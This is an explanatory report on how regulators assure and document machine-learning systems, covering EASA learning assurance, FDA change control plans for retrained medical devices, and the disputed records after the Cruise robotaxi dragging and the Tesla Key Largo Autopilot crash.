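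In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out high-level principles on applying existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, whole-system design, lifetime management, and documenting the safety argument. It also includes a four-box diagram, which was used in the second sandbox to describe a gradual move from AI with little autonomy and minor consequences of failure towards more demanding uses. A company can use the paper to structure its argument, but the principles are too general for it to judge whether a model that finds 80 per cent of items is good enough.

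### How EASA's learning assurance works

Aviation has long depended on detailed standards for software. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains why these standards do not fit learned models, using the example of software that finds a runway in camera images. Engineers can't describe every way a runway might look, so they use many images to fill in what the written requirements leave out. They then have to show that the images cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

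EASA's approach is called "learning assurance", which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. The steps form a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a developer of AI for aircraft, traces this W to an earlier report by the two organizations. The outer strokes are the V-model of requirements and tests, and the middle adds work on the data, the training and the trained model.

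The table follows the guidance that EASA published in March 2024 and applies it to an imaginary runway detector.

| Stage | Main records | What they could contain for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Users and their tasks; operating conditions, their ranges and how they depend on each other; expert review | Distance, approach angle, weather, time of day, camera blur |
| Data management | Data sources; quality and labelling requirements; every processing step; three separate data sets | Which airports the images came from, and how staff marked the runway edges |
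| Training | Model design and reasons for choosing it; training settings; learning curves; effects of later compression | Why the developers chose this network, and whether shrinking it to fit the aircraft's computer changed its results |
| Verification | Results on test data; independent checks of the data and learning; tests of the installed version | Miss rates on approaches that the developers did not use for training |
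| Recording in operation | Data for monitoring performance and investigating accidents | Camera images, detections and warnings of unfamiliar conditions |

Developers must keep linked records that trace each data set back through its intermediate versions to its source, and must show that they can repeat every operation on the data. If a runway detector misses a runway in fog, an investigator should be able to find out whether the developers had planned for fog, whether they had collected foggy images, and whether somebody later deleted those images as faulty.

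EASA suggests checking a data set's coverage by dividing each operating condition into ranges and counting the images in each combination of ranges, or cell. Six conditions with five ranges each give 15,625 cells. A million images would average 64 per cell, but thousands of cells could still be empty. Experts would have to decide which empty cells are impossible combinations and which are gaps in the data. EASA accepts that no single method is enough to establish whether a data set is complete, and that the assessment usually needs much expert judgement.

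### Putting a number on unseen conditions

EASA also asks developers to put a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in operation. One formula in the guidance gives a limit of

√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how complex the type of model is. Suppose d is 10,000, which is low for a modern image model, and δ is 5 per cent. With a million training images, the limit is 23 percentage points. A detector that got 1 per cent of its training images wrong could then get up to 24 per cent wrong in service. Developers would need about 1.2 billion training images to reduce the limit to one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks unless developers have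 an unreasonable amount of training data.

Developers can instead calculate a limit from test data that they kept separate, and this limit does not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a limit of √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)], where n is the number of test images and 1 − δ is the confidence level. About 15,000 images are enough for a limit of one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence.

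As with the pipe photographs, the images must be independent and represent actual use, so 15,000 images from a few landings would not be enough. Even one percentage point could mean an extra error in every 100 images, which is a lot in aviation. The rest of the system would have to tolerate such errors, for example by comparing many images or using another navigation aid.

This is one reason EASA limits what it will accept. Aircraft software levels run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to D, for failures with minor effects. EASA said in 2024 that it would at first reject ML components containing anything at level A or B. For models that learn without labelled data, it would accept only level D. It also ruled out lowering the level of items within an ML component. The Japanese plant guideline, by contrast, lets a plant lower a component's AISL by one step if it adds a suitable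 safety mechanism.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how people use a tool's output. EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on unchecked output for safety, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this principle, a tool for inspecting welds would need qualification if the radiographer saw only a sample of the films it cleared. EASA added that a human "in the loop" must have a workable role, not just be present.

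### Rules and standards still in preparation

The 2024 guidance, which is not law, covers AI that assists people and AI that acts while a person can oversee and override it. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition that adds highly automated systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. The agency took comments until 12 August.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the agency gave the public three months to comment. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In September, EASA did not list that proposal among its recent work.

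The proposed specifications also respond to the AI Act. EASA says they are meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies. Since July 2026, EU aviation rules on AI safety components have had to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet those requirements mainly through aviation rules.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposed requirements address transparency, human oversight and safety over a system's lifetime. Learning assurance can show a regulator how developers built and tested a model, but a pilot with a few seconds to react needs to know whether to trust its current output. EASA's guidance covers explanations for pilots separately, under human factors.

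The industry is writing its own standard for ML in aircraft systems. SAE, a US-based engineering association, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324. Aviation regulators can recognise such a standard as an acceptable way to comply with the law, as they already do for conventional aircraft software.

SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft of the standard for comment from 1 August until mid-September 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an FAA meeting that August, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. It is unclear whether the committee met that target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives June 2027 as the target for both a document with supporting information and a study of how the standard would need to change for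 reinforcement learning.

Manufacturers also lack agreed methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA tells developers which objectives to meet but offers no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two manufacturers could measure their data's coverage differently, and EASA would have to judge both methods.

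### A convincing argument or a defined set of records

ONR's goal-based approach makes it easier to propose something unusual. No standard covers how to judge falling drops of radioactive sludge, and a company does not have to wait for one. It can argue that the AI reduces overall risk, for instance by keeping workers away from radiation or clearing old waste sooner. It can also protect people by building a stronger wall instead of improving the model.

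The disadvantage is that the company does not know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and two assessors may disagree. The result also depends heavily on the skill of both sides. A well-written argument may distract from a missing record, as SMIRK's safety case showed. ONR says the second sandbox confirmed that a goal-setting system can accommodate AI better than one based on rules. The project is weak evidence for that, because no rule-based regulator examined the same proposals and nobody had to approve or reject them.

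A defined set of records makes omissions easier to spot. If the weld companies had to fill in EASA's table, a reviewer would expect the operating domain to include sound welds and would see that the data contained none. Suppliers can also prepare one file for many customers, and authorities can compare applications more easily. But such a file takes a lot of work, and regulators are slow to finish the rules. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and still has no final rules for ML in aircraft.

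The two regulators' approaches overlap. EASA expects developers to set and justify acceptable levels for many of their own measurements, so its reviewers, like ONR's, have to judge arguments. ONR, like EASA, expects test results, version control and records of training data. A company with a complete EASA file would have much of the evidence ONR expects for the claim that the system initially meets its requirements, but it would still have to show that using AI keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

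Safety departments can use both approaches without waiting for either regulator. They could ask a supplier for the records EASA describes, and then ask, as in the nuclear pilot, what would happen if the model failed every time. If the result would be a serious accident, more records about the model will not solve the problem.

Residents near a nuclear site can learn more about AI from ONR's sandbox reports than most neighbours of chemical plants can learn about the AI at those plants. The reports name the companies, describe the tasks and give some of the accuracy targets. But they cover proposals, and they do not include the test results residents would need to judge whether a finished system works. Passengers can read what EASA asks of manufacturers in its published guidance, but the guidance does not show how a particular aircraft system performed.

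Both regulators rule out or strongly discourage models that keep learning in operation. In its 2024 guidance, EASA says it will not accept such applications at this stage and asks developers to confirm that the system can't learn in operation. Participants in the nuclear pilot recommended locking the model and thought a continuously learning system was unlikely to be justifiable on safety grounds. They also noted that such a system could conflict with the licence conditions on plant modifications and operating instructions.

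Companies can still collect data in service, retrain the model separately and submit the new version for assessment. ONR does not think every change needs a complete new assessment. It wants companies to work out how a change affects the inputs, the model's behaviour and the safety functions that depend on the model, and to use that to decide how much to retest. It has not said how large a change can be before the old evidence no longer counts.

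## How US medical device rules document later changes to a model

A manufacturer that expects to retrain the model in a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely effects and the tests that each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

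Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Without one, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Most AI devices get authorisation through "clearance", in which the agency finds a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, counted 92 clearances of AI devices for cardiology in 2025, with a median review time of 149 days. At that speed, a company that retrained its model every three months would finish each new version before the agency had decided on the last. A shorter procedure had a median of 28 days, but only 11 of the 92 clearances used it.

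### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is not binding, so manufacturers may meet the law in another way. It replaced a 2024 version with the same title, and both recommend the same three parts for a plan. The 2024 version explains these parts at length and gives examples, including an imaginary alarm for intensive care. The alarm's model analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and the alarm sounds when a patient's condition starts to become unstable.

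| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | What it could contain for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether every hospital gets the same version | Retraining on more patients to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and update devices | New test patients, a required fall in false alarms, and a limit on any loss of sensitivity |
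| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | The risk that a model with fewer false alarms also misses more patients |

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the alarm detects. The test patients should generally come from different hospitals than the training patients.

The FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to its data, retraining method, tests and update procedure. Manufacturers can fill in this table even though they cannot trace what retraining did to the weights.

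A plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes, and the device must keep its intended use. Within those limits, FDA is more open to models that learn in operation than EASA or the participants in the British nuclear pilot are. It will consider plans that let software update itself, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for these updates. It also allows for versions adapted to a particular hospital. Two hospitals could then get different warnings about the same patient from products with the same name, so an investigator would need to know which version each was running.

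### Retraining a device that warns of heart failure

In July 2025, the agency cleared Anumana's software that examines an electrocardiogram (ECG) and warns of a low ejection fraction, which can be a sign of heart failure. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Innolitics lists the software among eight cardiology clearances that year that included a plan, but does not describe what the plan permits. The table shows how FDA's general rules would apply to a device of this kind if its plan covered retraining on more ECGs and adding new models of ECG machine.

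| Later change | What the manufacturer may do | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more ECGs from similar patients, with all tests passed | Release the new version under the plan | The data, test results, approval, version and updated labelling |
| Accepting ECGs from another company's machine, with all tests passed | Release it under the plan | The same, with results for that machine |
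| Retraining after which the model fails a test | Keep the old version in use | The failure and any investigation of its cause |
| Retraining with a weaker test than the plan specifies | Probably apply for a new authorisation | The departure from the plan and the new evidence |
| Warning of a different heart condition | Apply for a new authorisation | Evidence for the new use and a proposed plan for the modified device |

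FDA (2025) cleared a competing device, Tempus ECG-Low EF, without a plan 13 days earlier, so Tempus would have to judge under the ordinary rules whether even the first change in the table needed a new submission. A company with a plan may still need to apply again. BrightHeart, which makes software for ultrasound images, received a clearance with a plan on 7 May 2025. The agency received another application for the same product five days later and cleared it in June.

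How much protection a plan gives depends largely on its pass marks. FDA's alarm example uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original alarm detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. The lower 95 per cent confidence limit for a retrained version must then be at least 87 per cent. If that version detects 180 of 200 test emergencies, or 90 per cent, the limit is about 86 per cent and it fails. If it detects 450 of 500, also 90 per cent, the limit is about 87.5 per cent and it passes. The plan therefore needs to specify the statistical test and the number of cases as well as the margin.

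FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If manufacturers compared each version only with the one before and allowed a drop of up to 3 percentage points, five updates could each pass and still lower the alarm's sensitivity from 90 to 75 per cent.

In the same example, the manufacturer later finds that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. It needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The new claim would also change what the alarm means to a nurse, who has to know whether a patient is in danger now or may be in danger in an hour.

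FDA wants each plan to state that the manufacturer will record any failure it cannot resolve and will not release that version. However, the manufacturer may repeat a test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if somebody loaded the wrong test file, but a company could abuse it by retesting until a version passes, so reviewers again need a dated list of every test run.

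Under the rules that applied in 2024, manufacturers had to keep these records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after its release. Since February 2026, the rules have relied on ISO 13485, an international quality standard whose requirements FDA considers substantially similar overall to the earlier ones. By comparison, EU machinery law requires a record of each upload of safety software to be kept for five years. In the US, a new version also needs a new unique device identifier if the device must carry one. FDA also asks manufacturers how users will see the version when they review an output.

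### What the agency, hospitals and the public see

FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale, but it does not approve the results of each retraining. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file, where FDA can examine it during an inspection. When the manufacturer next applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the changes it has already made. FDA does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. A model could therefore be retrained several times before anyone outside the company sees the test results.

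Manufacturers still have a reason to follow the plan, because if they depart from it, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded". The agency can then seek to seize the device or obtain a court order to stop its sale.

| Evidence | FDA | Hospitals | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the device has a plan | Yes | Yes, if the labelling follows the guidance | Yes, in an online database |
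| Planned changes and pass marks | The whole plan | What the labelling or public summary includes | A summary without trade secrets |
| Results after retraining | In inspections, or as a summary in a later application | A summary of current performance in updated labelling | Only what the manufacturer publishes |

The database entry for a Bayesian Health device that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lists "No" under "Predetermined Change Control Plan Authorized" (FDA, 2026). Patients can look this up, but a "Yes" would not tell them whether the model had changed since its clearance.

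Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* covered by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a missed opportunity to improve devices. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, an earlier trade-press article, counted roughly three dozen authorised plans and noted that outsiders could see little of how well they worked. It is therefore hard to say whether retraining under a plan is as safe as under individual review.

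### How complete the public summaries are

Researchers scored 1,012 public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised up to December 2024. They looked for 17 kinds of information about how developers built each model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17.

The agency's advice seems to have helped only slightly. In 2021, FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for good machine-learning practice. Scores afterwards were 0.88 points higher on a 17-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23), and even the upper figure would be a small gain. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the principles caused the rise, because journals and hospitals may have begun to expect more information over the same period.

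*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* counted how many of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 had particular items reported.

| Information | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance studies | 46.1% |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% |
| A prospective study after the device went on sale | 9.0% |
| Race or ethnicity of the people studied | 3.6% |
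| A link to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy | 1.9% |
| Socioeconomic data | 0.9% |

A doctor who doesn't know the ages of the patients in a study cannot tell whether a heart warning that worked well in 70-year-olds has been tested on 30-year-olds. A single sensitivity figure could hide such a weakness, as SMIRK's overall miss rate did.

These studies measure only what the public can read. The agency may have received much more, so a score of 3 out of 17 does not show how much information its reviewers had when they approved a device. But a hospital comparing two devices from their public summaries will often have little information to compare.

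### Recalls and monitoring after approval

RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports a study by Siontis and colleagues of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent, on average 1.2 years after authorisation. Both figures are probably lower than they will be in the long term, because many of the devices were recent and any later recalls had not yet happened.

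A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety unless somebody is looking for failures. If the ECG software misses a patient with a weak heart, the doctor sees no warning and may not discover the mistake for years. Doctors can find such misses by giving ultrasound scans to a sample of patients who got no warning, just as a plant can inspect a sample of the pipes its model has cleared. Only 9 per cent of the devices in the scoping review had a reported prospective study after sale, so the public has little evidence that manufacturers make such checks regularly.

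A correct warning may also fail to help the patient. For example, a sepsis alarm can detect every case but save nobody if it sounds after doctors have started treatment. A team led by MIT researchers found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Not every device needs such a test, since some only sharpen an image.

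### Why manufacturers keep information back

The FDA leaves trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of its public documents. A change plan can be especially sensitive because competitors may learn from it which features a company intends to add. Training data can also be valuable, since a company may have spent years obtaining ECGs and paying doctors to label them.

*Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* scored the answers that developers of three medical AI tools gave about data, testing and intended use. The tools scored between 59 and 67 per cent. Two major obstacles to fuller answers were business constraints and the developers' limited information about data obtained from elsewhere. A company cannot publish patients' ages if its supplier never provided them, but a regulator might reasonably ask why the company relied on such data.

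Critics reply that users need this information to judge a device. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites the news site STAT, which found that the makers of only 73 of 161 AI products approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed how much patient data they had used for validation. It quotes the bioethicist Kayte Spector-Baghdady, who asked how people could otherwise "know the limitations of that AI instrument".

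The critics are more convincing on test results than on training methods. A competitor could learn a good deal from the exact training data and settings, but could not rebuild a model from a table of its miss rates by age. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products for openness, and the scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent. If commercial pressure forced companies to withhold this information, the range would probably be narrower.

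More disclosure would not automatically help everyone. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that the FDA's summaries may lack information that particular groups need, and that it is still unclear what that information is. A hospital's safety staff might want miss rates for each type of ECG machine, while a patient might want to know what happens if the software is wrong.

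### What industry could adopt

A plant's safety department could require a change plan for its corrosion model without waiting for a new law. The plan might let the supplier retrain the model every spring on new photographs from the same drone. It would set the pass marks in advance, require a comparison with the original model, and give every version its own number. It would also list changes that need a fresh assessment, such as ending an engineer's review of the photographs that the model leaves unmarked. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, EU suppliers of high-risk systems will have to document changes planned in advance anyway.

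Plants would find frequent retraining harder than hospitals do, because they have fewer failures to test on. If a model were retrained four times a year and had to pass the earlier 299-photograph test each time, the developers would need 1,196 new photographs of corroded pipes a year. At the corrosion rate assumed earlier, the drone would have to photograph about 60,000 pipes to get them. Most plants would have to retrain less often, accept a weaker claim about the model's performance, or reuse test photographs under strict controls.

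The method also depends on knowing beforehand what a good result looks like, which is much easier for an alarm than for a system that writes free text. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Other parts of the US system need a regulator with legal power. A safety department can refuse to install a new version, but its approval of a plan does not bind the authorities. It also cannot stop the supplier from selling an inadequate version to other plants, or inspect the supplier's files unless the contract allows it. The regulator could be an agency other than FDA. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce such plans. Each agency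 would still need the authority to approve changes in advance and to act when a manufacturer ignores the plan.

A public register of industrial ML components could be useful even if regulators did not approve every change. Residents near a chemical plant would learn more than US patients do if each entry gave the component's task, the date of its last update and the name of whoever checked the test results. The supplier would not have to reveal its training data.

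## Two vehicle accidents and the records that were withheld or disputed

Medical device makers hold most of the evidence about their models and decide, within the rules, how much of it outsiders see. Automated vehicle makers have the same advantage after an accident because they usually get the vehicle's log first. In San Francisco in 2023, regulators struggled to learn what a detailed log contained. After a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, an injured man and a bereaved family first had to prove that such a log existed.

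### What the Cruise taxi recorded

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company largely owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

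Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. It filed both reports with the state and published them (Cruise, 2024). Exponent used camera images, laser measurements, wheel speeds and the software's list of tracked objects to time events to a fraction of a second.

| Time from the taxi's contact with the woman | Event |
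|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0.3 seconds before | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| 0.25 seconds before | The taxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 seconds after | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
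| 5.8 seconds after | The software detects a wheel fault and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 seconds after | The taxi stops for good |

Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and classified the frontal collision as a side collision. This made the taxi try to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so it drove on. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, and the taxi finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

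Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the first impact. To avoid it, the taxi would have had to start braking the moment the woman landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Braking slightly later than that could still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

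These records are excellent evidence of what the machine did. The maintenance file also let Exponent rule out other explanations, because none of its 19 work orders, including one for a camera recalibration completed on the day of the accident, revealed a fault that contributed. The public copy of Exponent's report is less complete because Cruise redacted the software version and much of the analysis of how the taxi detected the collision.

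### What officials saw and heard

By 6:28 the next morning, Cruise staff had a 45-second video of the dragging from nine of the taxi's cameras. They held several briefings that day.

| Audience | First briefing on 3 October | Did Cruise mention the dragging? | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video call with a poor connection | No | Shown on the call only |
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Video call on which the recording broke off | No | That afternoon |
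| California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars | Meeting at which the parties dispute what Cruise showed | No | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Video call on which Cruise replayed the full recording several times | Yes, when officials asked | Shown on the call only |
| CPUC, which regulates passenger services as well as utilities | Telephone call | No | 19 October |
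| Journalists | A 21-second clip that ended around the moment of impact | No | Never |

Cruise planned to play the video and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA call, a company lawyer described the taxi's second movement as the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer about it. The video failed during the call, nobody at NHTSA asked about the movement, and the team did not raise it. One participant told a colleague afterwards that the recording had cut out before the taxi started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the video within three hours but did not point out what the agency had missed.

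The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the full version, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. Both sides may be remembering correctly, since a full recording that froze at the first stop would have shown officials only the first part. When the DMV asked for nine camera views from a longer period, Cruise produced a six-camera version without the low front views that showed the impact most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original.

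Cruise gave journalists the least accurate account. Its press team kept telling them that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, even hours after senior managers had learned that it hadn't. The managers had decided not to correct the statement, partly to avoid another round of news stories.

The city officials, who could see the video clearly, noticed the second movement at once but could not suspend Cruise's permits. In a later filing on Cruise's settlement, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, said that San Francisco relies on the CPUC for oversight of driverless passenger services and for information about them. The DMV eventually learned of the second movement from another government agency, and the public learned of the dragging from a city politician who spoke to *Forbes*.

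Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports, although a federal order required companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, neither the report Cruise filed after one day nor the update after ten days described it. Cruise described the dragging in a recall report on 2 November and added it to the crash report the next day, after GM had urged a fuller account.

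California's own reporting rules had a gap. The DMV's collision form asks for a description of the accident, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars with a testing permit. This taxi had a deployment permit, which allowed Cruise to use it for its public service. Under Cruise's interpretation, cars approved for public service had fewer reporting requirements after a collision than cars still being tested.

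### Safety staff without authority over disclosure

Cruise's engineers worked out what had happened long before its lawyers told any regulator. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, concluded from remote-assistance centre data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in a channel with 77 staff. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before that day's briefings, although some of those who gave the briefings said they had not.

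At midday, engineers and safety staff presented a full analysis to senior managers and asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and the safety staff had no authority to ground the fleet themselves. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case".

They also had no say over the reports to NHTSA. A paralegal wrote the first one, and a lawyer and the communications director had to approve it. The paralegal said he did not know about the dragging. For the second report, he could decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues for updates on the accident and on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal then reported that there were no updates.

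Wood had to play the video from a home computer with a poor connection. Quinn Emanuel thought that senior lawyers and government-affairs staff should have taken responsibility for explaining the accident. It recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every accident report, together with a lawyer who knows the regulations. This would give someone who understands the log a chance to stop an incomplete report, but only if managers cannot overrule that person without anyone noticing.

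Cruise had also kept poor records of its disclosures. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not establish which video he had played to the DMV. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path. Cruise's database recorded which employees had opened the accident file, but not whether they had looked at those photographs. A company that wants to prove it was open with regulators should log what it shows them, to whom and when, and send them a copy of the file.

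### The penalties and the question of intent

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. The agency says in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it can suspend permits immediately if there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. One ground for suspending the deployment permit was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV found that Cruise's silence about the second movement had made it harder to evaluate the vehicles in time. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

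The fines came to about $2.1 million.

| Authority | Penalty | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Reports every 90 days on software updates, traffic violations and safety measures, for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A safety compliance programme and annual reports, for three years |
| CPUC | $112,500 | Collision reports to the CPUC as well as NHTSA |

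In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), the CPUC counted 15 days during which Cruise had not given it a full account. The CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each day. Cruise offered $75,000, but the final penalty was the full $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum, but the 2023 ruling also cited a provision allowing penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more than any of the fines. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

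According to NHTSA's settlement, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four others that needed more detail about the incident and the role of the driving software. They concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, which regulators would have had little reason to investigate.

People still disagree about whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent. It pointed out that a company planning to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent the full video to NHTSA the same day. But the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors and no regulators. It also heard second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that GM was also a client of the firm and that the report does not cover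 GM's internal discussions.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The charge concerned the written report, so it does not prove that the staff who gave the briefings were dishonest, but it makes Quinn Emanuel's milder account harder to accept. The CPUC did not need to decide whether Cruise meant to mislead, because a company can break the CPUC's rules by leaving out essential facts, whatever its intent. That standard is more practical for accident reports, since outsiders can compare a report with a log far more easily than they can prove the writer's intent.

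### The missing data from Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

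Autopilot requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over, so the log mattered for a different reason than in San Francisco. McGee admitted he had not been watching the road. The open questions were what the car had detected, whether it had warned him, and whether Tesla should have let him use Autopilot on that road.

Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded around the crash. Tesla said it could not find the most important part. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla then found the snapshot on its servers. A lawyer for the company described its handling of the data as clumsy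 but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, arguing that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the collision. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal.

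The jury decided that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. It did not have to decide why the snapshot had been missing, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed evidence. The dispute still revealed a weakness that the Cruise case did not, because the Florida plaintiffs had to take Tesla's word that there was nothing more to hand over until they could examine the car's computer themselves. If the computer had been destroyed in the crash or scrapped afterwards, they might never have learned of the upload. In the Cruise case, regulators knew the company had a video and could demand it.

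### Crash reports and recorders

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, a US federal law, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the owner or lessee. These recorders typically store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements. These data could show that McGee was pressing the accelerator, but not whether the cameras had detected the parked SUV.

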